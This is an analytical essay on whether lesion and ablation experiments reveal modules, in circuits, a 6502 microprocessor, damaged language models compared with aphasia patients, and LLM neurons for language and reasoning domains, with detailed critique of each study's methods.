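In *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, Chater and Ganis (1991) did this with a flip-flop, a circuit that stores a single 0 or 1 and is the basic component of computer memory registers. They treated it as a device that receives a stream of "a"s and "b"s and can perform two tasks. In repetition, it outputs each letter as it arrives. In rehearsal, it takes one letter, keeps outputting it and ignores later ones. A control signal switches it between the tasks.

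The circuit consists of seven logic gates. The two AND gates are on when both of their inputs are on, the two OR gates are on when at least one input is, and the three NOT gates reverse a signal. They work together as follows:

1. One AND gate sends a "store b" signal if the input is "b" and the control is on. The other, with the help of a NOT gate, sends a "store a" signal if the input is "a" and the control is on.
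2. These signals go to the OR gates, each of which has a NOT gate after it. Each OR gate also receives the reversed output of the other, and this loop holds the latest letter.
3. During repetition the control stays on, so each new letter replaces the one in the loop.
4. During rehearsal the control is off. Neither AND gate can send a signal, so the letter in the loop stays there.

Chater and Ganis cut each wire in turn. They also made each AND and OR gate stay on, stay off or pass on only one of its inputs, and they short-circuited the NOT gates so that these no longer reversed anything. The results show a double dissociation:

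| Number of lesions | Repetition | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | impaired | normal |
| 9 | normal | impaired |
| 16 | impaired | impaired |

Repetition and rehearsal both use the circuit's AND gates, which control what enters the loop, and the loop itself, which holds it. A diagram with these two parts would be roughly correct, but the double dissociation seems to rule it out, because damage to either part should impair both tasks. A psychologist who knew only these results might instead infer separate modules for repetition and rehearsal, which the circuit does not have, plus a component that chooses between them and whose loss would impair both tasks.

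### Opposite losses from one gate

Damage to a shared part can spare one of the tasks because a gate can fail in several ways. The OR gate nearest the output is a good example. One of its inputs is the "store a" signal, and the other comes from the loop and is on while the loop holds an "a". The device outputs "a" if either input is on and "b" if neither is. Two kinds of damage to this one gate have opposite effects:

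| What the damaged gate passes on | Repetition | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| only the "store a" signal | normal | always "b" |
| only the signal from the loop | stuck on "b" after the first "b" | normal |

Both lesions make the gate wrong for exactly one of its four input combinations, so neither is more severe. Shallice's cross-over test assumes that damage leaves a component with some amount of a single capacity. Chater and Ganis point out that a gate has no such quantity. A damaged AND gate could in theory behave like any of the 16 possible two-input gates.

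However, half of this double dissociation depends on how they tested rehearsal. All five lesions that spared rehearsal made the device stick on "b" in repetition. Such a device can rehearse the first letter it receives if the loop starts with an "a", but after rehearsing a "b" it cannot rehearse an "a". Several rehearsal trials in a row would have shown that these lesions impaired both tasks. That would leave only the nine lesions that impaired rehearsal alone, which correctly suggest that rehearsal needs something repetition does not. This is the feedback in the loop. More thorough testing would have removed the evidence for two modules, though it would not have shown that both tasks use the same store.

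The errors were also more informative than the pattern of losses. After one lesion the device turned "aabab" into "bbaba", and in rehearsal it alternated endlessly between the two letters. The two-module diagram does not explain these errors, but an engineer would correctly suspect a broken NOT gate.

### Removing transistors from a processor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience, including lesions, to the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that is much larger than a flip-flop and performs more complex tasks. It ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. The processor repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers. Another team had photographed the silicon under a microscope and reconstructed how its 3,510 transistors connect,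 so Jonas and Kording could simulate the whole chip.

They tested the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. For each lesion, they forced one transistor to stay on and checked whether the game still drew its first frame. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games.

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,565 | 45% |
| all three games fail | 1,560 | 44% |
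| two games fail | 200 | 6% |
| one game fails | 186 | 5% |

(The counts add up to one more than the number of transistors on the chip.)

If one lesion stops only Donkey Kong and another stops only Space Invaders, the two games doubly dissociate. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude from this that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors belong to circuits with simple functions, such as adders, which any program can use.

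An invented example shows how damage to an adder could stop a single game. Processors add in binary, and when both numbers have a 1 in the same place, the adder has to carry a 1 to the next place. Suppose that a lesion prevents it from carrying out of the last place:

| Sum | Intact adder | Damaged adder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 4 (010 + 100) | 110, which is 6 | 110, which is 6 |
| 3 + 5 (011 + 101) | 1000, which is 8 | 110, which is 6 |

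If the lesioned transistor helps carry a digit in binary addition, the lesion will affect 3 + 5, which needs a carry, but not 2 + 4, which doesn't. It will therefore stop only Donkey Kong if that game has to add 3 and 5 before it can draw its first frame and the other games need only sums like 2 + 4. The transistor is necessary for Donkey Kong, but its function is not specific to that game. If a fourth game also needed 3 + 5, it would fail too, and the transistor would no longer look specific to one game. Jonas and Kording also doubt that their results would generalise to other games.

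The other counts are just as hard to interpret. The 1,560 transistors that every game needs could include parts of the clock that synchronizes the chip, which every program needs. The 1,565 that seemed to do nothing may well have functions, because forcing a transistor on makes no difference when it would have been on anyway, and some transistors may matter only after the first frame.

### Would larger lesions help?

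A stroke destroys far more than one neuron, so a fairer test might remove a whole group of transistors. These larger lesions would probably not produce failures specific to Donkey Kong. Without an adder, all three games would probably fail, and nobody would conclude that the adder was for one of them. Similarly, Bullinaria and Chater found striking dissociations after removing one connection from small networks, but not from larger ones.

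Jonas and Kording accept that removing something as large as the graphics chip might separate some broad functions, but they deny that locating a function amounts to understanding it. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, makes the same point with a story. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer and selects the few whose only problem is with video output. Their damage overlaps on the video card, so she correctly concludes that video requires the card, but she still doesn't know how the computer works.

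Brown's story is less discouraging for cognitive neuropsychology than it sounds. A psychologist who found that video and file storage can fail separately would have learned something true about the computer's architecture, and discovering architecture is the field's main aim. But the neuropsychologist had to select her cases, and Van Orden and his colleagues complained of the same selection with patients. A large lesion as irregular as stroke damage might also destroy half an adder and half of the component next to it.

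### Would better tasks help?

The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017) argues that the games were the wrong tasks. Damaging a processor to see whether it can still run Donkey Kong is like damaging a brain to see whether its owner can still play Donkey Kong. A better experiment would test the processor's general abilities, such as adding or comparing numbers.

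Jonas and Kording largely agree. They think the lesions could have been more meaningful if the processor had performed the same mathematical operation at every step. But they add that neuroscientists have the same problem, because it is extremely difficult to find behaviour that requires only one aspect of the brain. Even repeating a few digits requires hearing, memory and speech.

This objection is the strongest defense of patient studies, because psychologists rarely use tasks as complicated as a video game and can compare tasks that differ in only a few steps. For example, Warrington and Shallice let K.F. point to digits instead of saying them, which showed that speech was not his main problem. The three games don't allow this kind of comparison, because no two of them differ in only one known step.

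Jonas and Kording recorded only whether a game started, whereas psychologists also record the errors a patient makes. If Jonas and Kording had given the damaged adder a list of sums, an answer of 6 to 3 + 5 and a correct answer to 2 + 4 would have pointed to a fault in the carry, because in binary only the first sum requires carrying. G.R.'s misreadings were informative in the same way.

### Does it matter that the brain learns?

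Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016) quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calling the comparison of chip and brain "provocative, but misleading". The same processor can run many different programs, but in the brain, he said, "the software is the hardware", because learning changes the connections between neurons. Brains also have spare circuits that can compensate for damage.

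The experiment could never have found a part specific to Donkey Kong because the processor is hardware and the game is software, a list of instructions in memory. No transistor in the processor contains any of the game. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* draws a similar distinction between processors and the processes they carry out, and asks whether examining the processors is the best way to learn about the processes. A person's knowledge of word meanings, by contrast, depends on connections in the brain, and damage to them can destroy it.

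SelfAwarePatterns also argues that damage to a particular brain region very often removes a particular function, which we would not expect from a general-purpose computer. But 186 transistors on a general-purpose chip each stopped exactly one game when disabled, so specific losses alone do not show that a system has specialised parts for the tasks it loses. A system that learns its tasks may not have such parts either. Plaut and Shallice's network learned to read concrete and abstract words and, when damaged, lost them separately, although it had no component for either.

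Redundancy complicates lesion studies in a different way. Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes an experiment in which Vladimirov and colleagues used a laser to destroy small groups of zebrafish larvae's neurons that were active in step with swimming. Removing them often changed the fish's behaviour slightly instead of abolishing it, and the fish swam more often after losing one area thought to be important for swimming. Changes like these give researchers more information than whether a game starts, but inferring what the neurons do from them is no easier.

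### Looking for an adder

Jonas and Kording suggest that better theories would have helped, because they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. In 2016 slides titled *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, Kording proposed replacing the games with targeted instructions and choosing interventions that have few effects. No published study appears to have repeated the lesions on the 6502 in this way.

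Benster outlines an approach that starts from the smallest parts. A researcher would set the voltage on one transistor and measure its output, then do the same with a few connected transistors until the logic gates became clear, and then with a larger circuit such as an adder. The researcher would need to control the inputs to each part and know where each part ends. In the brain, those boundaries are still disputed.

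Engineers who analyse unfamiliar chips also face the problem of boundaries. *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (2023) describes a program that searches a circuit's wiring for carry chains, the connections that pass a carried digit along. It found the arithmetic unit in a simple 8-bit processor but did less well on two others, where its assumed boundaries differed from the unit's. With the correct boundaries, the method could identify what the unit did. On average, only 29 per cent of the carry-chain modules it found matched an operation it was designed to recognise. The method often failed even though it was based on a theory of what to look for, unlike Jonas and Kording's lesions.

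A complete simulation is no substitute for such a theory. Jonas and Kording had a complete simulation and could follow every transistor in it. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), written partly in response to them, proposes that reverse engineering should produce a short description that keeps the essential features of the system, so a stored copy of the whole system would not count.

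AI agents can now analyse chips they did not design by tracing the wiring and running simulations. In *HWRE-Bench*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents a specification and a circuit with eight planted faults, and asked for tests that would expose each fault. Under one set of instructions, a GPT-6.1 agent spent 33 per cent of its steps analysing the wiring and succeeded in six of nine valid runs. Under a second set, which described the same circuit as a black box, it spent 2 per cent of its steps on the wiring and succeeded in three of five. Instead, it wrote its own model from the specification and compared the model's outputs with the circuit's. There were too few runs to detect anything but a large difference in success, but the agent clearly used two different methods, and its scores alone would not have shown which one it was using.

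## Aphasia symptoms in damaged language models

Damage to a language model, unlike damage to a processor, can destroy part of what the system has learned. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups damaged language models and scored the output much as a clinician would score a patient's. Clinicians traditionally sort patients with aphasia into types such as Broca's, in which speech is slow and lacks grammar, and Wernicke's, in which it is fluent but makes little sense. If damaged language models showed the same types, these might result from disrupting any system that processes language rather than from how the brain is organised.

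### Models damaged to resemble two types of aphasia

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, compared two related models. OLMo is an ordinary transformer. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each of 16 layers has 64 small feed-forward networks, or experts, and uses only eight of them for each piece of text. The researchers worked in three steps:

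1. They trained copies of each model on transcripts from people with Broca's aphasia (313 samples) or Wernicke's aphasia (63 samples).
2. They ranked the units by how much they contributed to this learning. A unit was a whole expert in OLMoE and a single feed-forward unit in OLMo.
3. They disabled up to 2 per cent of the units, starting with the highest-ranked, and gave the model a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test.

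The intact models scored about 94 out of 100, just above the 93.8 cut-off for aphasia. Disabling the selected units lowered the score more than disabling the same number of random ones. The question "How are you today?" produced only "Yes" from OLMoE with Broca-related damage and "You are not an AI model." from OLMo with Wernicke-related damage. Wernicke-related damage lowered the score faster than Broca-related damage in OLMoE, but the two had similar effects in OLMo. Wang and colleagues conclude that language functions are easier to separate in a mixture-of-experts model such as OLMoE.

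The overall score is poor evidence for particular types of aphasia, because it combines speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into one number. Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia differ in which of these abilities fail, but patients with either type can have the same score. The comparison with random damage is also weak, because the ranking puts units with large weights and strong effects on the model's predictions first, and such units probably matter for any text. A fairer control would disable the units that contribute most to learning ordinary conversation.

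The study also reports that an automatic classifier assigned 80 to 95 per cent of outputs to the intended type of aphasia, but those outputs came from the copies trained on patients' transcripts, not from the damaged models. A model can learn to imitate a patient's speech without having any fault that resembles the patient's impairment.

### Scoring symptoms instead of types

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, scored 21 symptoms in five models of about one billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each lesion affected one of seven weight matrices in one layer. Four of these matrices belong to attention. The query and key matrices determine which earlier text the model draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what information it takes from there. The other three, the gate, up and down matrices, belong to the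 feed-forward part.

The researchers set 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of a matrix's weights to zero. They then gave the model 20 prompts for tasks such as describing a scene, repeating "catastrophe" or answering "Do you cut grass with an axe?" One model with a damaged key matrix wrote "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over, and one with a damaged gate matrix wrote little but "the". The researchers used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to mark each symptom as present or absent in 112,426 outputs and in 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcribed speech. The AphasiaBank texts included 1,000 from each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia.

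Attention and feed-forward damage produced symptoms about equally often, in 56.8 and 59.4 per cent of outputs, but the mixture of symptoms differed. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of 21 symptom rates was 3.73 percentage points (p = 0.0004), or 8.05 when Roll and colleagues removed the whole matrix. Feed-forward damage more often made the meaning unclear and tended to produce more stock phrases and off-topic answers. The paper associates attention damage with problems of fluency, although false starts were more common after feed-forward damage in its matched comparison.

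This is a difference between averages, like the difference between the two pathways in Plaut and Shallice's network. The researchers also tried to tell from the symptoms of a single lesion whether it had affected attention or the feed-forward part. In a model they had not used to set up the test, they were right about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The difference was in the same direction in all five models, but five are too few for a significant result when each model counts as one observation (p = 0.09).

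The description of the symptoms also depends on the scorer. Corrected for chance, a second language model's agreement with Gemini was 0.455 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and with a third scorer agreement was 0.026, hardly better than chance. The second model's raw agreement with Gemini was 93.6 per cent, but most symptoms are rare, and two scorers that nearly always mark "absent" will usually agree. Simple counts that need no scorer, such as how often words repeat, also differed between attention and feed-forward damage. The evidence that the two kinds of damage have different effects is therefore stronger than the evidence about what those effects are.

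Symptoms also varied with the depth of the damage. Models most often left out endings and function words after damage to the earliest layers. Several problems of meaning were most common after damage in the first half of the network, while false starts and apparent sound errors peaked about 60 per cent of the way through. Damage beyond about 70 per cent had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues suggest that the models process meaning and grammar early and the form of the output later. The evidence about sound errors is thin, because each such symptom appeared in only about 0.2 per cent of outputs on average. They are also sound errors only by analogy, since the models produce pieces of spelling rather than speech. For example, one damaged model named "kneec" as an object used for cutting.

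In a model with seven billion parameters, damage to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, but damage to several layers at once did. Damaging a quarter of their gate weights made 41 per cent of outputs repetitive, compared with 2 per cent for damage to the key matrix. Results from one-layer lesions in small models may therefore not apply to larger ones.

### How similar profiles hide different symptoms

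Roll and colleagues concluded that the damaged models were largely unlike people with aphasia. The table compares stories told by people in AphasiaBank with longer texts written by the models. Each figure is the average rate of the symptoms in that category:

| Symptoms | People's stories | Damaged models | Intact models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Grammar | 17.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
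| Fluency | 15.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Speech sounds | 4.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Repetition, stock phrases, drifting off topic | 14.2% | 33.4% | 32.3% |

The damaged models differ greatly from people but hardly at all from the intact models, so most of the difference from people cannot be an effect of damage. These were small models, and they always chose the most probable next piece of text, which encourages repetition. Averaging over mild lesions and late layers also hides the lesions that had larger effects. A better test of whether damage produces something like aphasia would compare patients only with models whose output clearly changed, and would subtract the symptoms those models had before the damage.

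A match with a clinical type can also mislead. Roll and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the average profile of each patient group with the profile for each damaged matrix. This measure depends on the relative sizes of the symptom rates, not on their overall level. If a patient group had rates of 40, 20 and 10 per cent for three symptoms and a damaged model had rates of 4, 2 and 1 per cent, the similarity would be perfect.

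Damage to the key matrix resembled anomic aphasia, in which the main problem is finding words, with a similarity of 0.81. Gate damage most resembled Broca's aphasia (0.67) and up damage most resembled Wernicke's (0.59), but only the match with anomic aphasia remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yet the models showed difficulty finding words in only 0.3 per cent of outputs, compared with 22.2 per cent of the human texts. The people without aphasia also resembled key damage more than any other kind (0.70). A researcher who reported only the best match would have missed these results and concluded that the models had anomic aphasia.

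A type of aphasia is partly defined by which symptoms tend to occur together. Speech-language experts marked symptoms by hand in 561 texts, 306 from people and 255 from language models. In the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms were at least modestly associated, compared with three in the model texts. Fifty of the human texts fitted the description of a classical syndrome, and none of the model texts did. These results are better evidence of a difference between people and models than the average symptom rates are, because they concern how symptoms combine and do not depend on an automatic scorer.

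### Naming pictures without speech sounds

A model that differs from people in a known way might be more informative than one that resembles them. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) used LLaVA 1.6, a vision-language model with 13 billion parameters that can name pictures. LLaVA builds words from pieces of spelling, and they argue that it has nothing like the second step of the two-step model, in which a speaker retrieves a word's phonemes. If so, a damaged LLaVA should resemble patients in errors of word choice but not in errors that depend on sounds.

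The researchers added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time and varied the amount of noise and the share of units affected. They repeated each condition 50 times, which produced about 37 million naming attempts. They compared these with the responses of 88 people with aphasia, who named the same 175 pictures in a total of 1,007 sessions. For each type of response, they correlated how often each picture produced it in the patients with how often it did so in the model. This is more demanding than comparing overall proportions, since a model could make the right number of semantic errors on the wrong pictures.

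| Response | Prediction | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | match | 0.50 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| unrelated word | match | 0.44 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| mixed error | match | 0.41 | 0.27 to 0.52 |
| semantic error | match | 0.32 | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| no response | uncertain | 0.42 | 0.29 to 0.54 |
| nonword that sounds like the target | uncertain | 0.35 | 0.21 to 0.47 |
| formal error, such as "mat" for "cat" | no match | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.26 |
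| neologism, a nonword unlike the target | no match | 0.08 | −0.06 to 0.23 |

All six definite predictions were correct. Yang and colleagues conclude that choosing a word and assembling its sounds are separable stages in people.

### Whether this avoids circularity

They present the result as a way out of a circular argument. The two-step model has separate parameters for choosing words and for retrieving phonemes because its designers put them there. When lowering the second parameter produces nonwords, the simulation partly repeats what they assumed. LLaVA has a real advantage here because nobody designed it to model the stages of speaking, so its results could easily have contradicted the prediction.

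However, the argument still uses the two-stage theory to determine which errors count as depending on sounds. The claim that LLaVA has no equivalent of the second stage is also partly circular. English spelling reflects pronunciation, and written text contains rhymes and misspellings, so a model could learn something about how words sound. Yang and colleagues accept that spelling and sound overlap, but reply that the overlap is not enough. Their decisive evidence is the missing correlation for formal errors, which is the result that the missing stage is supposed to explain. To avoid this circularity, researchers could test whether the undamaged model can identify rhymes, or look inside it for a code for sounds, as Levy and Geva looked for a code for digits.

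Nonwords are another difficulty because, in the two-step model, they arise only when a speaker retrieves phonemes. They should therefore have behaved like formal errors, but their correlation was 0.35. Yang and colleagues suggest that patients and the model produce nonwords by different mechanisms, but on the same pictures because both find those pictures hard. If so, the other matches could have the same explanation. "Stethoscope" was hard for both, but the patients' most common error was a nonword and the model's was a semantic error.

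Shared difficulty might even explain why formal errors did not match. Long, rare words like "stethoscope" tend to be hard, but few other words sound like them, so formal errors may depend less on difficulty than other errors do. Researchers could test this by controlling for word length and frequency when calculating the correlations.

### What a missing correlation can show

A correlation can be low because one of the two measures is unreliable:

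observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability in patients × reliability in model)

A true correlation of 0.4 will appear as only 0.2 if the model's rates are perfectly reliable but the patients' rates have a reliability of 0.25. Yang and colleagues report reliabilities above 0.998 for every type of response, but they obtained these by comparing repeats of the model. The patients' rates could be much less reliable, particularly for errors that only a few people make.

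Formal errors did not match, although they made up 6.3 per cent of responses, while semantic errors (2.7 per cent) and mixed errors (1.5 per cent) did, so rarity alone is not a good explanation for the mismatch. These appear to be the model's rates, so they do not rule out a problem with the patients' data. The automatic classifier that labelled the model's responses is an unlikely cause, because it was least accurate for nonwords, which matched, and relabelling 15 per cent of the responses at random did not change the pattern. A consistent mistake could still matter, for instance if the classifier treated fragments of the model's words as neologisms.

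The contrast between types of error is also less sharp than it looks in the table. One correlation can differ significantly from zero and another not, without the two differing significantly from each other. Similarly, a patient with one impaired score and one normal score may not have a dissociation. If we treat the correlations for semantic and formal errors as independent, the difference between them is only just significant (p ≈ 0.05). The correlation for formal errors reached 0.27 when the researchers damaged layer 19. That was the highest of 40 layers, but they accepted peak correlations of 0.21 to 0.27 as matches for correct responses in four smaller models.

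Those smaller models matched patients on only one or two types of response, but the researchers had run them with different software, so either size or software may explain the result. When the researchers ran the 13-billion-parameter model with that software, it also lost most of its matches. The pattern of six matches and two failures therefore depends on how they ran the experiment as well as on LLaVA's architecture. This seriously weakens the inference that a stage is missing.

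Dell's and Levelt's theories both separate words from their sounds, so even a result that held across many models would not settle the older dispute between them. Yang and colleagues propose the better experiment of adding a speech-trained component to a model like LLaVA. If formal errors then began to match while the other correlations stayed much the same, that would be good evidence that those errors depend on sounds.

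### Projecting a model's errors onto the brain

An overlapping team had already linked the same model's errors to brain damage. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) first used patients' errors to predict the amount of damage in each of 24 left-hemisphere regions, with data from 214 people for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion. They then entered the damaged model's proportions of each error type as if they were a patient's, and obtained a predicted lesion. They compared this prediction with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most like the model's, and with the lesions of five patients chosen at random. The predicted lesion matched that of the similar patients better than chance in 67 per cent of the naming conditions and 68.3 per cent of the sentence conditions.

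This procedure takes only a list of proportions, so any source of the same proportions would get the same predicted lesion, even a program that picked error types at random with the right probabilities. The result shows that LLaVA's mixture of errors often falls within the human range, and that such mixtures carry some information about where patients' lesions are. Fridriksson and colleagues caution that a match does not imply that the model and the brain share a mechanism, or that the model reproduces the brain's anatomy.

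Their own results illustrate the caution. When LLaVA's errors were mainly phonemic (formal errors and nonwords), the predicted lesions lay along a pathway that researchers associate with speech sounds. If LLaVA has no stage for assembling sounds, as Yang and colleagues argue, the projection assigned its errors to a pathway for a process it doesn't have.

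## Whether ablation shows modules in language models

The aphasia studies compared damaged language models with patients. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) instead compared models with a theory of the healthy brain, in which separate networks handle language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), social reasoning and reasoning about physical objects. They wanted to know whether language models develop the same division without anyone building it in. Using 46 tasks from these four domains and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they found the neurons that mattered most for each task, then ablated them to see which other tasks the model got worse at. A neuron here is a single unit in the feed-forward part of a layer, and each model has 1.3 to 2.5 million of them.

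### How attribution patching ranks neurons

Ablating every neuron separately would take more than a million runs for each problem. Han and colleagues used a faster estimate called attribution patching, which works as follows:

1. The researchers write two versions of a problem that differ slightly but have different answers. "The keys on the table" needs "are", and "The key on the table" needs "is".
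2. They run the model on both versions and record how active each neuron is just before the answer.
3. They calculate each neuron's gradient, which is how much a small change in its activity would shift the model's preference between the two answers.
4. They multiply the gradient by the difference in activity between the two versions, and add up the results for all the problems in the task.

Three invented neurons show what this score rewards:

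| Neuron | Activity for "keys" | Activity for "key" | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| detects plurals and affects the verb | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| detects plurals but does not affect the verb | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| affects the verb but is equally active for both sentences | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The score is only an estimate, because it assumes that the effect of a change in activity is proportional to the size of the change.

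Han and colleagues listed the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. With lists of 1,500 neurons, tasks would share about 343 neurons within a domain and 87 across domains. Two random lists of that length would share one or two neurons, so the domains are far from completely separate.

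### Selective losses after ablation

For the ablation experiment, Han and colleagues chose neurons using one task and tested the model on another, for all 2,070 ordered pairs. The losses in this table are in percentage points of accuracy:

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
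| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

Formal reasoning has the most tasks and accounts for about two-thirds of the within-domain pairs, so it has the most influence on the last row. If the four domains counted equally, the average losses would be about 19 and 2.4 points.

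The result for language is the clearest. Ablating the neurons for language tasks hardly affected reasoning, and ablating the neurons for reasoning tasks lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points. This double dissociation easily passes Shallice's cross-over test for resource artefacts. The evidence for a separate social domain is weaker, because the difference between its within-domain and cross-domain losses was not significant (p = 0.07 or 0.15, depending on the comparison).

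### Earlier results for reasoning

Earlier attempts to separate kinds of reasoning by ablation had mixed results. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) used a localizer, a method from brain imaging that picks out the units that are more active in one condition than in a closely matched one. Ablating the units it picked out for language impaired performance on language tasks.

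In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach with reasoning in 11 language models and 5 vision-language models. To find units for reasoning about other people's minds, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about misleading photographs. For mathematics, they compared hard sums with easy ones. Setting the most active 1 per cent of units to zero did not impair performance significantly more than zeroing random units. Zeroing the units chosen with sums even impaired performance on false-belief tests more than zeroing the units chosen with the false-belief stories.

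Two differences in method could explain why Han and colleagues found more separation than Jamaa and colleagues. First, a localizer can select a neuron that responds to the contrast but has no effect on the answer, like the second neuron in the example above. Second, Jamaa and colleagues ablated entries in the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. All the earlier layers add to this list, so a single entry is less likely than a neuron inside a layer to have only one function. Jamaa and colleagues suggest using more varied test material and looking inside the layers.

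### Shared formats and shared answers

Tasks in the same domain resemble each other in ways unrelated to reasoning. The social tasks mention people and feelings, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same layout, with two solved examples before the question. A model might use the same neurons for tasks in the same domain because the prompts look alike.

Han and colleagues tested this by grouping the tasks by how similar their prompts were. They scored how well each grouping matched the four domains, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best measure of prompt similarity, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, scored 0.39, and shared vocabulary scored 0.12. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted. This effect was much smaller after allowing for sentence meaning (a coefficient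 of 0.14) than after allowing for any of the other measures (0.38 to 0.47). Similar wording therefore doesn't fully explain the overlap, though it could explain part of it.

Their other control was GPT-2, an early model with 124 million parameters. It did well on the language tasks but failed at reasoning, usually because it preferred the same answer to both versions of a problem. If the problems or the method produced the four groups automatically, GPT-2 should have shown them too. Instead, its results separated language from everything else, with little sign of three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues call the effect in GPT-2 an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model. But by their own measure of effect size, it was about half as large as in the large model with the weakest effect (0.37 compared with 0.68).

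The GPT-2 result is evidence against an automatic effect of the method. But GPT-2 mostly ignored the difference between the two versions, so there was little for attribution patching to detect. The result therefore doesn't show whether a model that solves the problems would group them by reasoning or by another shared feature, such as answer type. Nikankin and colleagues found that many neurons for arithmetic simply raise the scores of certain numbers. Such a neuron would also help with several of the code tasks, because their answers are numbers, and it would look like a neuron for formal reasoning.

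The language tasks have a similar problem. Five of the eight depend on whether a word is singular or plural, so they could share neurons for grammatical number without sharing a general language system. A study of 67 points of English grammar in seven models supports the narrower interpretation (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*). In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) used a more varied set of language tasks and found little overlap among them.

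Hanna and colleagues compared circuits, the smallest sets of components and connections that can still perform a task when the researcher ablates everything else. They also tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another. By this second measure, the language tasks did belong together, because their circuits performed other language tasks better than they performed tasks such as reasoning or recalling facts. Whether the same models look modular can therefore depend on how researchers measure the similarity between circuits.

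### How selection favours separation

Attribution patching cannot find everything that a task needs. A neuron that is equally active for both versions of a problem, like the third neuron in the example, scores zero even if the model could not answer without it. Components that the model uses for every question are therefore likely to be missing from every list. The processor study, by contrast, did reveal parts that every game needed. None of the controls addresses these omissions, because they all use the same scores.

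The scores also come only from the point just before the answer, when the model has already processed most of the sentence. If ablating language neurons leaves reasoning intact, we can infer that choosing "are" over "is" involves different neurons from choosing the answer to a sum, but the model may still use its knowledge of language to understand the question before it reasons.

The results also depend on how many neurons are listed. When Han and colleagues kept 5 per cent of neurons instead of 0.1 per cent, the lists overlapped by 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them, compared with about 2.6 per cent for random lists. In the one model they tested this way, ablating the neurons on the longer lists lowered accuracy by 43 points within a domain and by 17 points in other domains. The neurons most important for a task are therefore fairly specific to its domain, but many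 of the others are not. Tasks that fail separately may still share most of their mechanisms, as in Chater's example of the two allergies.

A selective loss also doesn't show what the ablated neurons compute. Han and colleagues looked at this in only one example, in which a model explained how heat affects a rubber band. After they ablated language neurons, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right, and after they ablated neurons for physical reasoning, it got the physics wrong in correct grammar.

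### Zeroing, averaging and swapping

Researchers can ablate a neuron in at least three ways. Suppose that a neuron's activity is 4 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 2 when it is singular, and that the test sentence has a plural subject:

- Zeroing sets the activity to 0. If the neuron is never at 0 in normal use, later layers receive a signal that they never met in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone.
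- Averaging sets it to 3. This removes the information about number but keeps the usual level of activity. The neuron may still rarely be at 3, and no real text may put all the ablated neurons at their averages together.
- Swapping sets it to 2, the value from the singular version of the sentence. Hanna and colleagues prefer this method because the value is one that the neuron really takes. But the other neurons still respond to a plural subject, and that combination may never have occurred in training.

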